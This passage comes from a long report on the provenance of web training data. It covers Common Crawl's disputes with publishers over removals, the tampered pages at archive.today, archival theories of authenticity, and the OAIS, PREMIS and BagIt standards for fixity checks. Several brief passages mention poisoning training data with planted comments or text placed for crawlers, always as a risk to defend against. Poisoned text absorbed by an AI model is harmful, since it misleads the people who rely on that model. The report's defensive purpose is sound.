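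Removing material from Common Crawl's files would not have removed it from the copies either. PPC Land counts more than 50 training datasets derived from the archive besides C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and people have downloaded these datasets tens of millions of times.

The Internet Archive, a separate non-profit, also holds pages that it doesn't show in its Wayback Machine, which lets people view old web pages. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), The Guardian allows the Internet Archive to crawl its site but has its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's interface, so a reader who finds no copy of an article there can't conclude that the Archive has none.

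The Atlantic also accused Common Crawl of collecting articles that readers must pay for. Many news sites send the full text to the browser and then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it stores the whole article. Skrenta denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls. He had earlier explained on Common Crawl's mailing list that publishers often leave an article open for 7 to 30 days to attract search engines, and that the crawler sometimes arrives then. Both could be happening, and in either case the capture accurately copies what the server sent, though it may differ from what a reader would have seen on the site.

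Common Crawl's funding is also disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023. Skrenta described donations from organisations, including some AI companies, as a small fraction of Common Crawl's operating needs and wrote that no donor has any control over what it collects or removes. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers in the United States and abroad, calculated that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors tied to leading AI companies or data brokers. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, because Skrenta compared donations with operating needs while the Alliance calculated a share of total donations.

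### The opt-out registry and the publishers' letters

Common Crawl's staff had been fairly open about the Times articles with people who asked. In *Questions on News Common Crawl data*, a mailing list thread, Zhang (2025) asked why a published paper had Times articles when a search of Common Crawl had turned up no subscription content. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied in August 2025 that the crawler had collected Times pages in the past, that the newspaper had since demanded their erasure, and that users should avoid them. That advice makes sense only if the articles were still in the collection, but anyone who relied on the search page would have thought they were not.

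In the same thread, Skrenta promised a list of hosts that people should keep out of training datasets to avoid complaints from "potentially litigious publishers". Common Crawl (2025) released the list in September as its Opt-Out Registry, explaining that many downstream users did not know about the legal notices it had received. A developer can use the registry to drop all pages from the listed hosts. But in the announcement, Common Crawl described the material only as content whose owners had asked for exclusion from its crawls, and did not repeat Skrenta's advice about training datasets.

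In *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter to Skrenta dated 29 April, the News/Media Alliance objected that nothing on the registry page warned users against using the listed content. The page was also hard to find, because its link was one of 27 at the bottom of the home page. Some of the Alliance's members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier, without result. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove content promptly on request, to forbid the use of its archive for AI, and to add publishers' contact details to the registry so that developers could ask for licences. It also attached a long list of further domains to add to the registry.

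The registry has changed with little explanation. One version of the announcement, with the same title and date, has a note from Common Crawl that the post "has been marked as obsolete", but it does not name a replacement. In November 2026, Common Crawl's website menu still linked to that post, now under the label "Opt-Out Ledger". A developer who wants to respect the registry should therefore record when they downloaded it.

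*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that a second trade body, Digital Content Next, took a harder line in June 2026. The group, which represents many large US publishers, sent a cease-and-desist letter through its lawyer, demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting, keeping or sharing its members' protected content and remove what it already held. According to the letter, Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was complying with publishers' instructions, then claimed much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. That account of the cost, if accurate, supports the view that removal was expensive, not impossible. The lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements to publishers amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

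Skrenta declined to comment on the letter specifically. He told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop standards that let site owners state whether AI developers may use their content. Tobitt found more than 900 news sites under the News/Media Alliance's entry in the registry. None of the post titles listed on Common Crawl's blog from May to early November 2026 mentions either letter.

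### Altered pages at archive.today

The operator of archive.today changed pages stored in its archive. The service keeps copies of web pages that users submit, and is not connected with the Internet Archive. English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it, on some 400,000 pages, largely so that readers could check a source after the original had disappeared or gone behind a paywall.

After the blogger Jani Patokallio wrote about who might be running the service, its operator added code to the page where visitors prove they are human, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. The code made visitors' browsers flood Patokallio's blog with requests. Users of the technology forum Hacker News reported the script in January 2026, and Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February about whether to keep linking to the service.

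The argument was mostly about safety until 18 February, when evidence emerged that the operator had edited some of the stored pages, putting Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator had used. Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that on 20 February the editors decided to stop using the service, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. French Wikipedia also blocked it, but an administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects on the basis of one community's decision.

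People noticed the edits because the attack on the blog had already made them suspicious. One editor posted archived copies of the tampered pages in the discussion so others could inspect them even if the operator changed the pages back. A reader who did not know about the feud and followed a link to one of the tampered pages would have seen what looked like an ordinary stored page at its usual address.

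Some editors thought the decision hasty. VampaVampa complained that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering (the article's own dates imply a longer gap), and that one unusual incident was little evidence about the rest of the archive. A few days earlier, Mitchsavl had told another critic of the decision that an operator who edits pages over a personal quarrel could use an automated tool to do the same to large parts of the archive. Nobody outside the service knows how many pages the operator has altered. Users can compare copies of a page that survives elsewhere, but if it exists only at archive.today they have to rely on the operator's word, which they have had much less reason to trust since February 2026.

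Some editors wanted to keep the links mainly because of those unique copies. Several suggested moving the pages to Wikipedia's own servers with a tool that would remove the scripts. This would have protected readers from malicious code but preserved any text that the operator had changed. Similarly, a web crawler that visits an altered page accurately records the altered text.

### Changes that the holders announced

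Common Crawl's *Errata* lists 21 faults, usually with the crawls affected and sometimes with the name of the person who reported the problem. None of the 21 concerns the captures hidden at publishers' request.

Common Crawl's notice *Missing WARC File* identifies a file that has disappeared from the June 2017 crawl, along with the text extracted from it. The index still lists the file's pages, so a developer who follows one of those entries finds no file, but can learn why from the notice. The file of headers and links for the same pages survives, so developers can still tell what is missing.

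A harmless change can mislead someone who hasn't heard of it. Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* explains that the size limit for captures rose in March 2025. As a result, a long page that its publisher never touched could appear to grow fivefold between two crawls, and its hash would change. A researcher looking for tampered pages would have to rule out this explanation first. In March 2026, Common Crawl also reported a dramatic rise in the number of pages fetched over IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and traced it to a feature in one of the crawler's software libraries.

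The most serious entry concerns the list of sites the crawler skips. According to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*, a faulty version of this list went into use on 22 September 2022. It blocked 23 domain endings, including co.uk, com.br, com.au and co.jp, which are common among businesses in Britain, Brazil, Australia and Japan. Common Crawl corrected it on 27 October 2023, 13 months later, and apologised for the mistake and for taking so long to find it.

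Until then, developers had no notice of the problem. They could have seen that British sites were scarce, but a site can be missing from a crawl for many reasons. In *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, Nayak (2025) asked the organisation whether there was any way to find out which sites it doesn't crawl, and since when. The faulty list shows why developers would want a record of this.

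The notice gives no count of the lost pages and no estimate of the effect on any corpus or model. The effect would depend largely on how many crawls a corpus uses. A corpus built from a single crawl in early 2023 would contain nothing captured directly from co.uk addresses. FineWeb and Dolma 3 each draw on about a hundred crawls, so they could still include most long-lived pages, captured before or after the gap. They would mainly lack pages that appeared and vanished within those 13 months, unless another site had republished them.

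The accounts of the publishers' dispute don't measure an effect on models either. Measuring it would require training two models on data that differ only in the missing text, much as Li and colleagues did to compare text extractors. Their results on tables suggest that an average over many general tests might miss the loss of British business pages, while questions about British businesses could reveal it.

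LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, handled its withdrawal more openly. It took the list of images offline in December 2023 and publicly explained that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it released a cleaned list under a new name, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched records supplied by child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. LAION could not recall copies of the old list that people had already downloaded, but anyone who still had one could compare it with the new list and delete the same links. The new name also lets developers state which list a model used.

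A model described as trained on "the Pile" after 2023 may have used either the original text corpus or a version with parts removed. The research group EleutherAI released the original at the end of 2020. It included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance had copies taken down with copyright notices. Other people then published versions without the disputed parts, while those who had downloaded the original kept it.

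Hosted datasets can change more often and with less publicity. When a program requests a Hugging Face dataset by name, it normally receives the latest version. A developer can request a fixed version by its commit identifier, a code that marks one saved state of the files, but only while the owner keeps that state available. After the owners of *fineweb-2* combined its earlier history into a single entry, someone with an older identifier might no longer be able to retrieve the matching files. A developer who needs to show later exactly what a model trained on has to save the files, or at least their hashes, when downloading them.

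## What archivists mean by an authentic record

Archivists have dealt for centuries with people who alter stored documents or insert false ones. Their theory of authenticity developed from work with the records of governments, courts and churches, and parts of it fit web pages badly. But it sets out in detail what the holder of a collection has to show before others can trust the contents.

### Forged charters and the study of form

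In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic if a temple, treasury or public archive had kept it. In *Diplomatics*, the archival scholar Luciana Duranti (1989) recounts how people exploited this by depositing forgeries in record offices. Sixth-century Roman law introduced rules for recognising forgeries, but these covered only documents of the time, while many political and religious claims rested on much older ones.

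In 1358–59, Duke Rudolf IV of Austria commissioned a set of forged charters to raise his rank, including grants supposedly made by Caesar and Nero. The Holy Roman Emperor asked the poet Petrarch to examine them, and he declared them fake. Kastenhofer notes in *The logic of archival authenticity* that a later emperor from Rudolf's family nevertheless acknowledged the charters in 1453, and they became law.

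Diplomatics, the study of the form and origin of documents, grew out of a dispute over royal charters. In 1675, Daniel van Papenbroeck published general principles for judging old parchments and used them to wrongly declare a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. This cast doubt on a whole class of royal charters, most of them held at the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine from that monastery, replied in 1681 with the treatise that founded the discipline. He had compared about 200 documents by their material, ink, script, abbreviations, set phrases, seals and other features. A charter was suspect if these features did not fit its supposed date and place of issue.

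The approach still catches forgeries. Kastenhofer describes papers in the UK National Archives that seemed to show the British government had Heinrich Himmler assassinated. Examiners identified them as forgeries because the paper and typeface did not exist in the period. Web captures also have features that can reveal a forgery. For example, a 3 MiB Common Crawl capture dated 2019 would be suspicious because it is well over the size limit at the time.

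Diplomatics works best on documents whose makers followed rules. Duranti concedes that it may reveal little about an amateur photograph or a mother's message, and much web text is just as informal. For example, no particular form distinguishes a genuine comment under a blog post from a planted one.

Duranti also separates three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it. It is diplomatically authentic if its form follows the practice of the time and place it names and the right person signed it. It is historically authentic if its content is true. In the Middle Ages, people who lost a charter in a fire sometimes wrote a new one with the same content and a counterfeit seal. The replacement was legally and diplomatically false but historically authentic, since its owner held the rights it described. A properly issued birth certificate with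 the wrong date of birth is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically false. The capture of the Saturn article with the false claim about the rings is a roughly similar case. In later work, Duranti and other archivists use "authentic" more narrowly and treat the truth of the content as a separate matter.

### Keeping each creator's records together

Diplomatics deals with records one at a time and archival science deals with them in bulk, according to Duranti and MacNeil's description of their joint research on electronic records. The central rule for records in bulk is the principle of provenance, which French and Dutch archivists developed in the nineteenth century. Under this principle, an archive groups records by the person or organisation that created them, rather than by subject as a library does with books. A fonds is the whole body of records that one creator made or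 received in the course of its activities.

Archivists must not mix the records of different creators or disturb the order in which a creator kept them, because a record's neighbours are evidence about it. A letter refusing a building permit means more when it is filed between the application and the appeal, and a forged refusal is easier to notice there because it has to agree with both.

Makers of web corpora break both rules. They pool text from millions of sites and discard most of the pages, so a document's neighbours in a training file usually have nothing to do with it. In the earlier example, a stranger buys a hospital's lapsed domain. Anyone who read the site's captures in date order would see miracle cures replace appointment times and ward numbers. A developer using a shuffled corpus would see a single page of medical advice at a hospital's address. If the dataset maker has kept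 the addresses and capture dates, the developer can regroup the pages, but only those that the crawler fetched and the filters kept.

### Jenkinson on unbroken custody

In its dictionary, the Society of American Archivists defines chain of custody as the succession of offices or persons who have held materials since their creation. The term matters largely because of Sir Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist whose manual appeared in 1922. Jenkinson reasoned that officials keep records for their own and their successors' use, and that if the records then pass only from office to office, or to an archivist, no outsider can tamper with them. "Given an unbroken custody," he wrote, "the possibility of forgery is practically nil."

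Jenkinson allowed two exceptions, which Kastenhofer quotes. A break in custody may have gone unnoticed, or one body may have made the record and another preserved it. The second exception covers practically every page in Common Crawl, since the publisher makes the page and the crawler's operator keeps the copy. Jenkinson's argument also depends on people writing for their own information, whereas web publishers write for strangers and attackers plant poisoned text for crawlers to collect.

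Duranti's *Archives as a Place* traces the idea of custody to Roman law, in which an archive was a public place where deeds would remain uncorrupted. In 1664 the German jurist Ahasver Fritsch added that a document in an archive was authentic only if a public officer had sent it there, the place belonged to a sovereign authority, and the document had a permanent place among others already accepted as authentic.

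By the 1990s, many archivists thought electronic records had made it impractical for archives to take custody of records. Charles Dollar argued that records keep their integrity best in the systems that produced them, and that no archive could afford to maintain everyone's obsolete software. He therefore thought archives should set standards, inspect the creators' systems, and take custody only as a last resort. Duranti objected that people have a conflict of interest when they keep records that may be used against them. She wanted a neutral third party to hold the records once the creator no longer needed them for business.

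The edits at archive.today support her objection, since the operator who kept the pages was also a party to the dispute behind the changes. But outsiders discovered the edits because they could see the pages and compare copies. This fits the argument of *The Inverted Archive* (2022) that people can judge the authenticity of open government data only after it has left the archive for public view. For web collections, a neutral keeper and independent copies both seem worth having, because a neutral keeper has less reason to alter a page and independent copies let others find out if someone does.

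Custody is a weaker defence against insertion. Between 1986 and 1996, the con man John Drewe sold paintings forged by John Myatt. Buyers rely on records of a painting's past owners, so Drewe forged invoices and letters and slipped them into the files of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum, where anyone who checked found them among genuine documents. Drewe made between £1 million and £2.5 million before his former wife alerted the authorities. Kastenhofer observes that archives had mostly guarded against theft and had given little thought to people adding material.

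A comment planted under a well-written article gains credibility in much the same way. Even if Common Crawl kept perfect custody of that page from the moment of capture, its copy would still include the comment.

### Authentic, reliable and accurate

Most later archival work follows the distinction between authenticity and reliability that Duranti draws in *Reliability and Authenticity*. Authenticity concerns only what happens to a record after it is completed. A record is reliable if people can treat it as standing for the fact it is about, as an official treats a citizenship certificate as proof that its holder is a citizen.

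In Duranti's account, a record's reliability depends only on how complete its form is and how closely its makers controlled the procedure for creating it. A complete record usually needs at least a date and a signature, which ties a person to the content. Duranti compares two memos from the same manager. One is signed and goes through the records office, while the other goes straight to an employee's e-mail address with no further control. The employee can act on the first memo but ought to check the second, even though both are originals.

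A record cannot become more reliable after it is made. Duranti gives the example of an electronic message written under no particular rules, which does not become reliable when someone seals or time-stamps it. The definition quoted by InterPARES Trust, a later research project, likewise makes reliability the sole responsibility of whoever makes the record.

In *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World*, Heather MacNeil explains the same distinction in terms of witnesses. Reliability rests on the record-maker's claim to have been present at the event, and authenticity rests on the record-keeper's claim to have preserved the account intact. She traces the approach to the philosopher John Locke, who advised judging testimony by the number, skill and integrity of the witnesses, and by whether others contradicted them.

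*The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records* (Duranti, 2007) lists accuracy, meaning that the facts in a record are correct, as a separate property. A trained observer who records the temperature every hour from a faulty thermometer produces a reliable record with inaccurate figures. A statement can also be accurate when nobody has good reason to rely on it, such as an anonymous commenter's correct guess at the temperature.

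Most web text is unreliable by Duranti's standard, whether or not it is true. Writing about offices in the mid-1990s, she already thought electronic records were the product of the sloppiest record-making in history. The standard could still help a developer choose between sources. A hospital's dosage table with a date, a named pharmacist and a known review procedure deserves more weight than a forum post giving the same dose. Filters that score style and length don't measure how a text was produced. Checking for names and dates wouldn't either, because someone trying to poison the data could invent a pharmacist. The developer would need evidence from outside the page that the review took place.

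### The InterPARES requirements

InterPARES, an international research project that Duranti directed, turned these ideas into a checklist for electronic records, *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002). Its researchers drew on more than thirty case studies of systems for tasks such as accounting, patents and student registration, according to a summary by InterPARES (2002). All of these systems belong to organisations with offices, procedures and staff responsible for the files.

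In this scheme, how much of a record has to stay the same depends on the message it was meant to convey. An e-mail may only need to keep its text, names and dates, but a map has to keep its colours and layout.

The benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, concern the creator and support a presumption that the creator's records are authentic. The baseline requirements, B.1 to B.3, concern the preserver, usually an archive, and let it issue copies that it certifies as authentic. Together, the two sets cover what InterPARES calls a "chain of preservation", which starts when someone makes the record.

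Requirement A.1, the longest of the eight benchmark requirements, is that certain facts stay permanently linked to each record. Some establish the record's identity: its author, writer, sender and addressee; the matter it deals with; the dates it was made, sent, received and filed; its attachments; and its archival bond, or connection to the other records of the same activity. The offices responsible for the record, any later annotations and any technical changes help to show its integrity. The other seven requirements concern the creator's procedures.

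| Requirement | What the creator must have done |
|---|---|
| A.2 Access | Decided who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and enforced it, normally with a log of every such action |
| A.3 Loss and corruption | Set up ways to prevent, discover and correct damage, such as regular back-ups |
| A.4 Media and technology | Planned for ageing disks and obsolete software, so that records survive each move intact |
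| A.5 Documentary form | Fixed the form that records take in each procedure |
| A.6 Authentication | Where the law or the organisation requires it, laid down who authenticates which records and how |
| A.7 Authoritative copy | Where several copies exist, established which one is official |
| A.8 Transfer | Determined which documentation goes with records when they leave the live system |

The presumption of authenticity grows stronger as a creator meets more of these requirements, and meets them more fully. InterPARES sets no pass mark. The presumption is a matter of degree because it rests on indirect evidence. Good access rules and back-ups make tampering less likely and easier to discover, but they don't prove that a particular letter is unaltered.

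If the evidence supports only a very weak presumption of authenticity, or none, InterPARES calls for verification, which means examining the records themselves. An archivist may compare them with copies held elsewhere or with a register of incoming and outgoing mail, analyse the text or the medium, study the system's logs, or ask a trusted third party. This takes far more work per record, so archives rely on the presumption where they can.

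By contrast, a preserver must meet all the baseline requirements before certifying a copy. B.1 requires controls over transfer, storage and copying, including unbroken custody, monitored security procedures, and copying that leaves the content unchanged. B.2 requires a record of each act of copying: the date, the person responsible, how the copy relates to what the creator handed over, and how copying affected its form, content and use. If a copy is known to lack some of the elements that express its identity and integrity, users must have easy access to that information. B.3 requires the archive's description of the whole fonds to include changes to the records since their creation. The description then authenticates the records as a body and the relationships among them, which a certificate for a single document can't do.

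### The Saturn capture against the checklist

Applying the checklist to the capture of the Saturn article raises the question of who created the record. Under the InterPARES definition, an organisation's fonds includes records it received and set aside, so the capture is Common Crawl's record of a server's response. But Wikipedia produced the article inside it, which is usually why developers want it. The table shows what the WARC record supplies for each fact listed in A.1.

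| Attribute | What the WARC record supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Author and writer | An address at Wikipedia | The people who wrote the text |
| Sender | The requested URL and the server's IP address | Lasting proof that the server was Wikipedia's |
| Matter | The server's response, with the article in it | The reasons for the latest edits |
| Dates | Last change at 10:57:28, capture at 14:52:51 | The date of each passage |
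| Archival bond | A place in a WARC file from a particular crawl | Earlier versions of the article and its editors' discussions |
| Attachments | The addresses of the pictures | The pictures |
| Responsible office | Common Crawl, through the file's place in its archive | Anyone at Wikipedia who answers for the content |
| Annotations and technical changes | A header with the page's size before unpacking | Faults discovered later, which Common Crawl lists elsewhere |

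The record's two hashes don't correspond to any item in A.1. They are more relevant to A.3, because they can help someone discover corruption.

For the remaining benchmark requirements, a developer has to look beyond the record. Common Crawl's policy of never editing published WARC files bears on A.2, though the capture doesn't show who can overwrite one. A file from the organisation's June 2017 crawl has disappeared, which is evidence against it on A.3. The WARC standard settles the documentary form for A.5 and helps with A.4 by making it more likely that future software can read the files. There is no signature to count towards A.6. Common Crawl's own copy is the obvious candidate for the authoritative one under A.7. A.8 depends on whether the next intermediary passes on the address, date and file path.

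None of this covers the publisher's own controls. The capture doesn't show who could edit the article that morning, how Wikipedia protected its database or whether anyone reviewed the last change. Wikipedia publishes much of this elsewhere, but most sites don't.

The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong presumption that a server at this address sent Common Crawl this response at 14:52:51, but only a weak presumption about who wrote the text and under what controls. For Wikipedia, a developer can then verify the capture by comparing its wording with the version in the article's public edit history. For a small company's website, the developer may have only another archive's copy to compare it with, if one exists.

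The baseline test applies to derived corpora. InterPARES accepts a "simple copy", which reproduces only the content of the original, so dropping Wikipedia's menus and page layout doesn't necessarily fail the test. Dropping the table of Saturn's physical data changes the content and fails B.1, however carefully the dataset maker documents it. FineWeb's addresses, file paths and published code partly meet B.2, but a maker who publishes only finished text can't meet it.

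### Archives as products of power

Since the late twentieth century, many archival theorists have rejected the idea that archivists are impartial guardians of evidence. Terry Cook described a shift from guarding evidence to shaping a society's memory, since archivists decide what to keep and how to describe it. Verne Harris, writing about South Africa after apartheid, called the surviving record "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" because officials had destroyed some records and archivists had kept only some of the rest.

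Tom Nesmith's idea of societal provenance extends a record's provenance to the social conditions that shaped it. His example is a journal that a fur trader kept on birchbark in 1802–03. On the traditional view, its provenance is the trader and his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith adds the Aboriginal people who had long written on birchbark, the trader's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. Ketelaar (2025), in *Celebrating change in archives*, similarly holds that the meaning and authenticity of a fonds change as it moves through time and space.

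MacNeil takes the criticism seriously. She notes that a signature, including a digital one, can support a record's truth but can also close off questions about it. Access controls and logs protect records, but they also extend an organisation's surveillance of its staff. Still, people want to hold their leaders to account and need trustworthy records to do it. She therefore keeps the tests of reliability and authenticity, but treats them as human constructs that archivists should go on revising. This approach seems right for web data too. The InterPARES table above omits much of what matters about the Saturn article, but the gaps it shows are real.

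Some archival scholars have applied the wider view to AI. Jo and Gebru had urged machine-learning researchers to learn from archives, and Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021), in *Archives and AI*, proposed applying recordkeeping principles to the data behind AI systems. Sharper critics argue that AI researchers have adopted a narrow, legalistic idea of provenance. Their main target is the Data Provenance Initiative, which traces the sources and licences of training datasets. They say its researchers treat the creator of a work chiefly as a single copyright holder, and tracing provenance chiefly as a way to avoid lawsuits, which leaves out the people who label data, the people whom the data describe and the communities that the resulting models affect. The critics also doubt that a standard form can capture provenance, and would rather train "data archivists" to investigate and interpret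 where datasets came from.

The legal focus has a practical justification, since a developer can look up a licence but can't easily interview everyone behind a billion pages. But it is a poor guide to poisoning, because a poisoner may hold the copyright in every word and license it freely. The wider view handles planted comments better because it assumes that a page has several makers. A developer who credits the whole page to the site's owner will miss that a stranger wrote the comment. InterPARES already asks for the writer's name where the writer differs from the author, so recognising several makers doesn't require a new theory.

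Social context can also show where to look. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used Reddit posts to find crawler traps in Common Crawl. But a poisoner who discloses nothing won't leave posts like these to follow.

Much of the wider view is not about authenticity but about whose words are in a collection, whose are missing, and who decided. These questions apply to the faulty exclusion list that Common Crawl used in 2022–23. Even if every capture from that period passed each test of authenticity, the collection would still underrepresent businesses in Britain and Brazil.

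## Custody records and checks that data has not changed

InterPARES expects an archive to keep unbroken custody of its records and to document each time it copies them. Digital archives now do this routinely, using a few shared standards. A developer can apply most of these standards to a web crawl, but they are designed for suppliers who cooperate, and such suppliers are rare on the web.

### Packages, event logs and hash manifests

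The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is a reference model that sets out the jobs an archive has to do and the information it has to keep, and leaves the choice of software to each archive. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of space agencies, wrote it, and libraries and other cultural institutions also adopted it. The current, third edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). Its introduction includes a warning, absent from the 2020 draft, that information is "more and more easily altered or faked". "Open" refers to how the committee developed the standard, and an OAIS archive can be closed to the public.

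Material moves through an OAIS archive in packages. A producer sends a submission package, the archive turns it into an archival package, and a user receives a dissemination package made from the archival package. According to the draft of the current edition, CCSDS (2020), an archival package needs five kinds of information besides the content and whatever people need to read it. The right-hand column lists the nearest equivalent of each for a WARC file from Common Crawl.

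| Information | What it covers | For a WARC file |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Origin, later changes and successive holders | The headers in each record, and Common Crawl's errata |
| Context | Why the content exists and how it relates to other content | The crawl that the file belongs to |
| Reference | Identifiers | The file's path |
| Fixity | How the archive makes sure that nobody has altered the content without documenting it | Hashes |
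| Access rights | Licences, legal limits and access controls | Common Crawl's terms of use and its Opt-Out Registry |

Under the draft, the archive must record provenance from intake onward, and the producer should supply the earlier history.

Many archives record what happens to their files using PREMIS, a data dictionary for preservation metadata. A PREMIS event record gives the type of event (an intake, a copy, a fixity check), its date and time, its outcome, the files involved, and the person, organisation or program responsible. For each hash, PREMIS (2015) has fields for the algorithm, the value and whoever computed it. It matters who computed the hash because one computed by the crawler at capture can be used to detect changes over a longer period than one computed by a developer after download. A file can have several hash entries from different parties, but the entries are optional,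 so an archive can follow PREMIS without storing any hashes.

BagIt is a simple format for transferring files. A "bag" is a folder containing a subfolder of content and a manifest, a text file that lists each content file's path and hash. The recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest to find any missing, extra or altered files. A bag can also list web addresses from which the recipient fetches some of the files, which is useful when a crawl is too large to send. Like the hashes inside a WARC record, the manifest doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite it along with the files, so a careful sender gives the recipient the manifest's own hash through another channel.

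### Fixity checks and audits

A fixity check tests whether a file has changed since an earlier time. Newman and Rife (2017) recommend a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 over a simple checksum, which is designed to catch accidental transmission errors and is easy for a forger to match. The SHA-1 hashes in Common Crawl's records are more secure than a simple checksum but less secure than SHA-256. Since 2017, researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the author of a page could prepare matching harmless and harmful versions in advance. Matching the hash of a page that someone else wrote is far harder. A developer who computes new hashes should still use SHA-256.

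Archives repeat these checks on a schedule, because disks decay and staff make mistakes long after a successful delivery. APTrust, a US consortium of academic libraries, describes its practice in *4.4.1.2 Monitoring integrity of AIPs*. It validates each package on arrival against its rules for bags, then runs continuing fixity checks. It also protects the hashes separately from the content, so that an accident or intruder is less likely to affect both.

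Even established archives often lack a hash from the source. KB, the national library of the Netherlands, asks publishers to send a checksum with their files, but not all do. Without one, it compares file sizes or tests whether the package unpacks. Either test would detect a broken download but would miss a change from "safe" to "fake" in a medical article if someone repacked the files afterward.

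All this depends on the archive doing what it claims. After OAIS appeared, institutions began calling themselves "OAIS-compliant" with little agreement on what that meant beyond using its vocabulary. ISO 16363 gives auditors a way to test such claims. The second edition, ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2025), groups its measures under three headings: the organisation (including its staff, money and contracts), its handling of digital objects, and its infrastructure and security. Auditors look for documented policies and logs of completed actions, and do not accept spoken assurances.

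An audit covers risks that hashes can't detect, such as the risk that the organisation holding the data is about to run out of money. An auditor of Common Crawl would presumably ask about the missing file from the June 2017 crawl. But a good result would only be evidence about the organisation's practices, so a developer would still have to check the files.

### One crawl release on its way to a training run

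If a developer took in Common Crawl's November 2026 release and ran its own storage this way, each transfer would add to the log.

| Transfer | What the log should contain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher to Common Crawl | Time, URL, server address, headers and hashes, all in the WARC record | Who wrote the text, and whether other visitors got the same page |
| Common Crawl to Amazon's storage | Path and size of each file, and when it last changed | Who can overwrite it |
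| Amazon's storage to the developer | Path, size and SHA-256 hash of each file, time of download, program used and person responsible | Whether the file changed before the download, unless someone hashed it earlier |
| Intake area to permanent storage | Results of the arrival checks, location of each copy, dates of later fixity checks | Nothing new, if staff keep the log properly |
| Permanent storage to text extraction | Hashes of the input, extractor with its version and settings, hashes of the output | Whether the extractor dropped something important |
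| Finished corpus to the training team | A bag with its manifest, and the recipient's validation result | Which of the files the training run reads |

For a single file, the event record of the third transfer might state that a named engineer used version 2.1 of a download program to fetch the file at 09:14 UTC on 3 December 2026, and that the program computed the file's SHA-256 hash and found the expected size.

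When the data arrives, the developer can check sizes and also recompute the hash of every page to compare it with those in the WARC record and the index. This would expose damage in transit, but not a change by someone who controls both the record and the index. The developer's own hash is the first one in the chain that nobody at Common Crawl or Amazon can alter, so computing it sooner shortens the period in which a change could go unnoticed.

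Extracting text from a WARC file produces a file with a different hash, so the WARC file's hash can't be used to verify the text. In OAIS terms the text is a derived package, and if the extractor has dropped something, such as a table of Saturn's physical data, nobody can rebuild the original from it. A later fixity check on the text shows only that it hasn't changed since extraction. To confirm that the text came from the capture, the developer has to keep the WARC file and rerun the same version of the extractor.

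The largest gap is at the top of the table. Under OAIS, a producer and an archive should negotiate a submission agreement that settles formats and delivery, and the producer should supply the material's history. Common Crawl fetched the November pages from 41.2 million hosts, nearly all of which had negotiated no such agreement, so documented custody begins at the capture.

### Archived pages that change when someone opens them

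Developers can download Common Crawl's WARC files, but most web archives let outsiders see only a replayed version of each page. When someone opens a page in the Wayback Machine, software takes the stored page, changes its links to point to the archive and adds a banner. The visitor's browser then loads the images and runs the scripts. Outsiders who want to check such an archive have to hash this replayed page.

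Aturban, Klein and colleagues, in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested whether hashes can verify that archived web pages have not changed. They loaded each of 16,627 pages, captured from 1996 to 2017 and held in 17 public archives, 39 times in an automated browser over about 14 months. Each time, they computed one hash for the page and its images, style sheets and scripts, a median of 32 such files per page. They excluded the archives' banners and used the unmodified stored text wherever an archive offered it, so that routine adjustments would not register as changes.

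| Result over 39 downloads | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same hash every time | 1,920 | 11.55% |
| Between 2 and 38 different hashes | 12,037 | 72.39% |
| A different hash every time | 2,670 | 16.06% |

In total, 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash. About 40% had done so by the second download, which came within two days of the first.

The causes were mostly innocent. One page had a script that picked one of three header pictures at random. Each time one archive delivered its pages, an anti-spam service altered the e-mail addresses on them. When an archive lacks a picture from the date of the capture, it substitutes the copy nearest in time, which can change as the collection grows. On 17 November 2017 the researchers opened a Wayback Machine page that was missing a picture. Their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the picture from the live web, and the next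 day the page included it.

A WARC file on a disk runs no scripts and loads no images, so its hash stays the same unless someone rewrites the file or the disk fails. Aturban and colleagues accept that ordinary hashing works on stored files. Their result therefore doesn't undermine hash manifests for Common Crawl, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to check Common Crawl against the Wayback Machine or who buys text that a broker collected from replayed pages.

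A hash that stays the same can also mislead. One archive in the study returned an error for every page in three successive downloads, and comparing those downloads showed no change.

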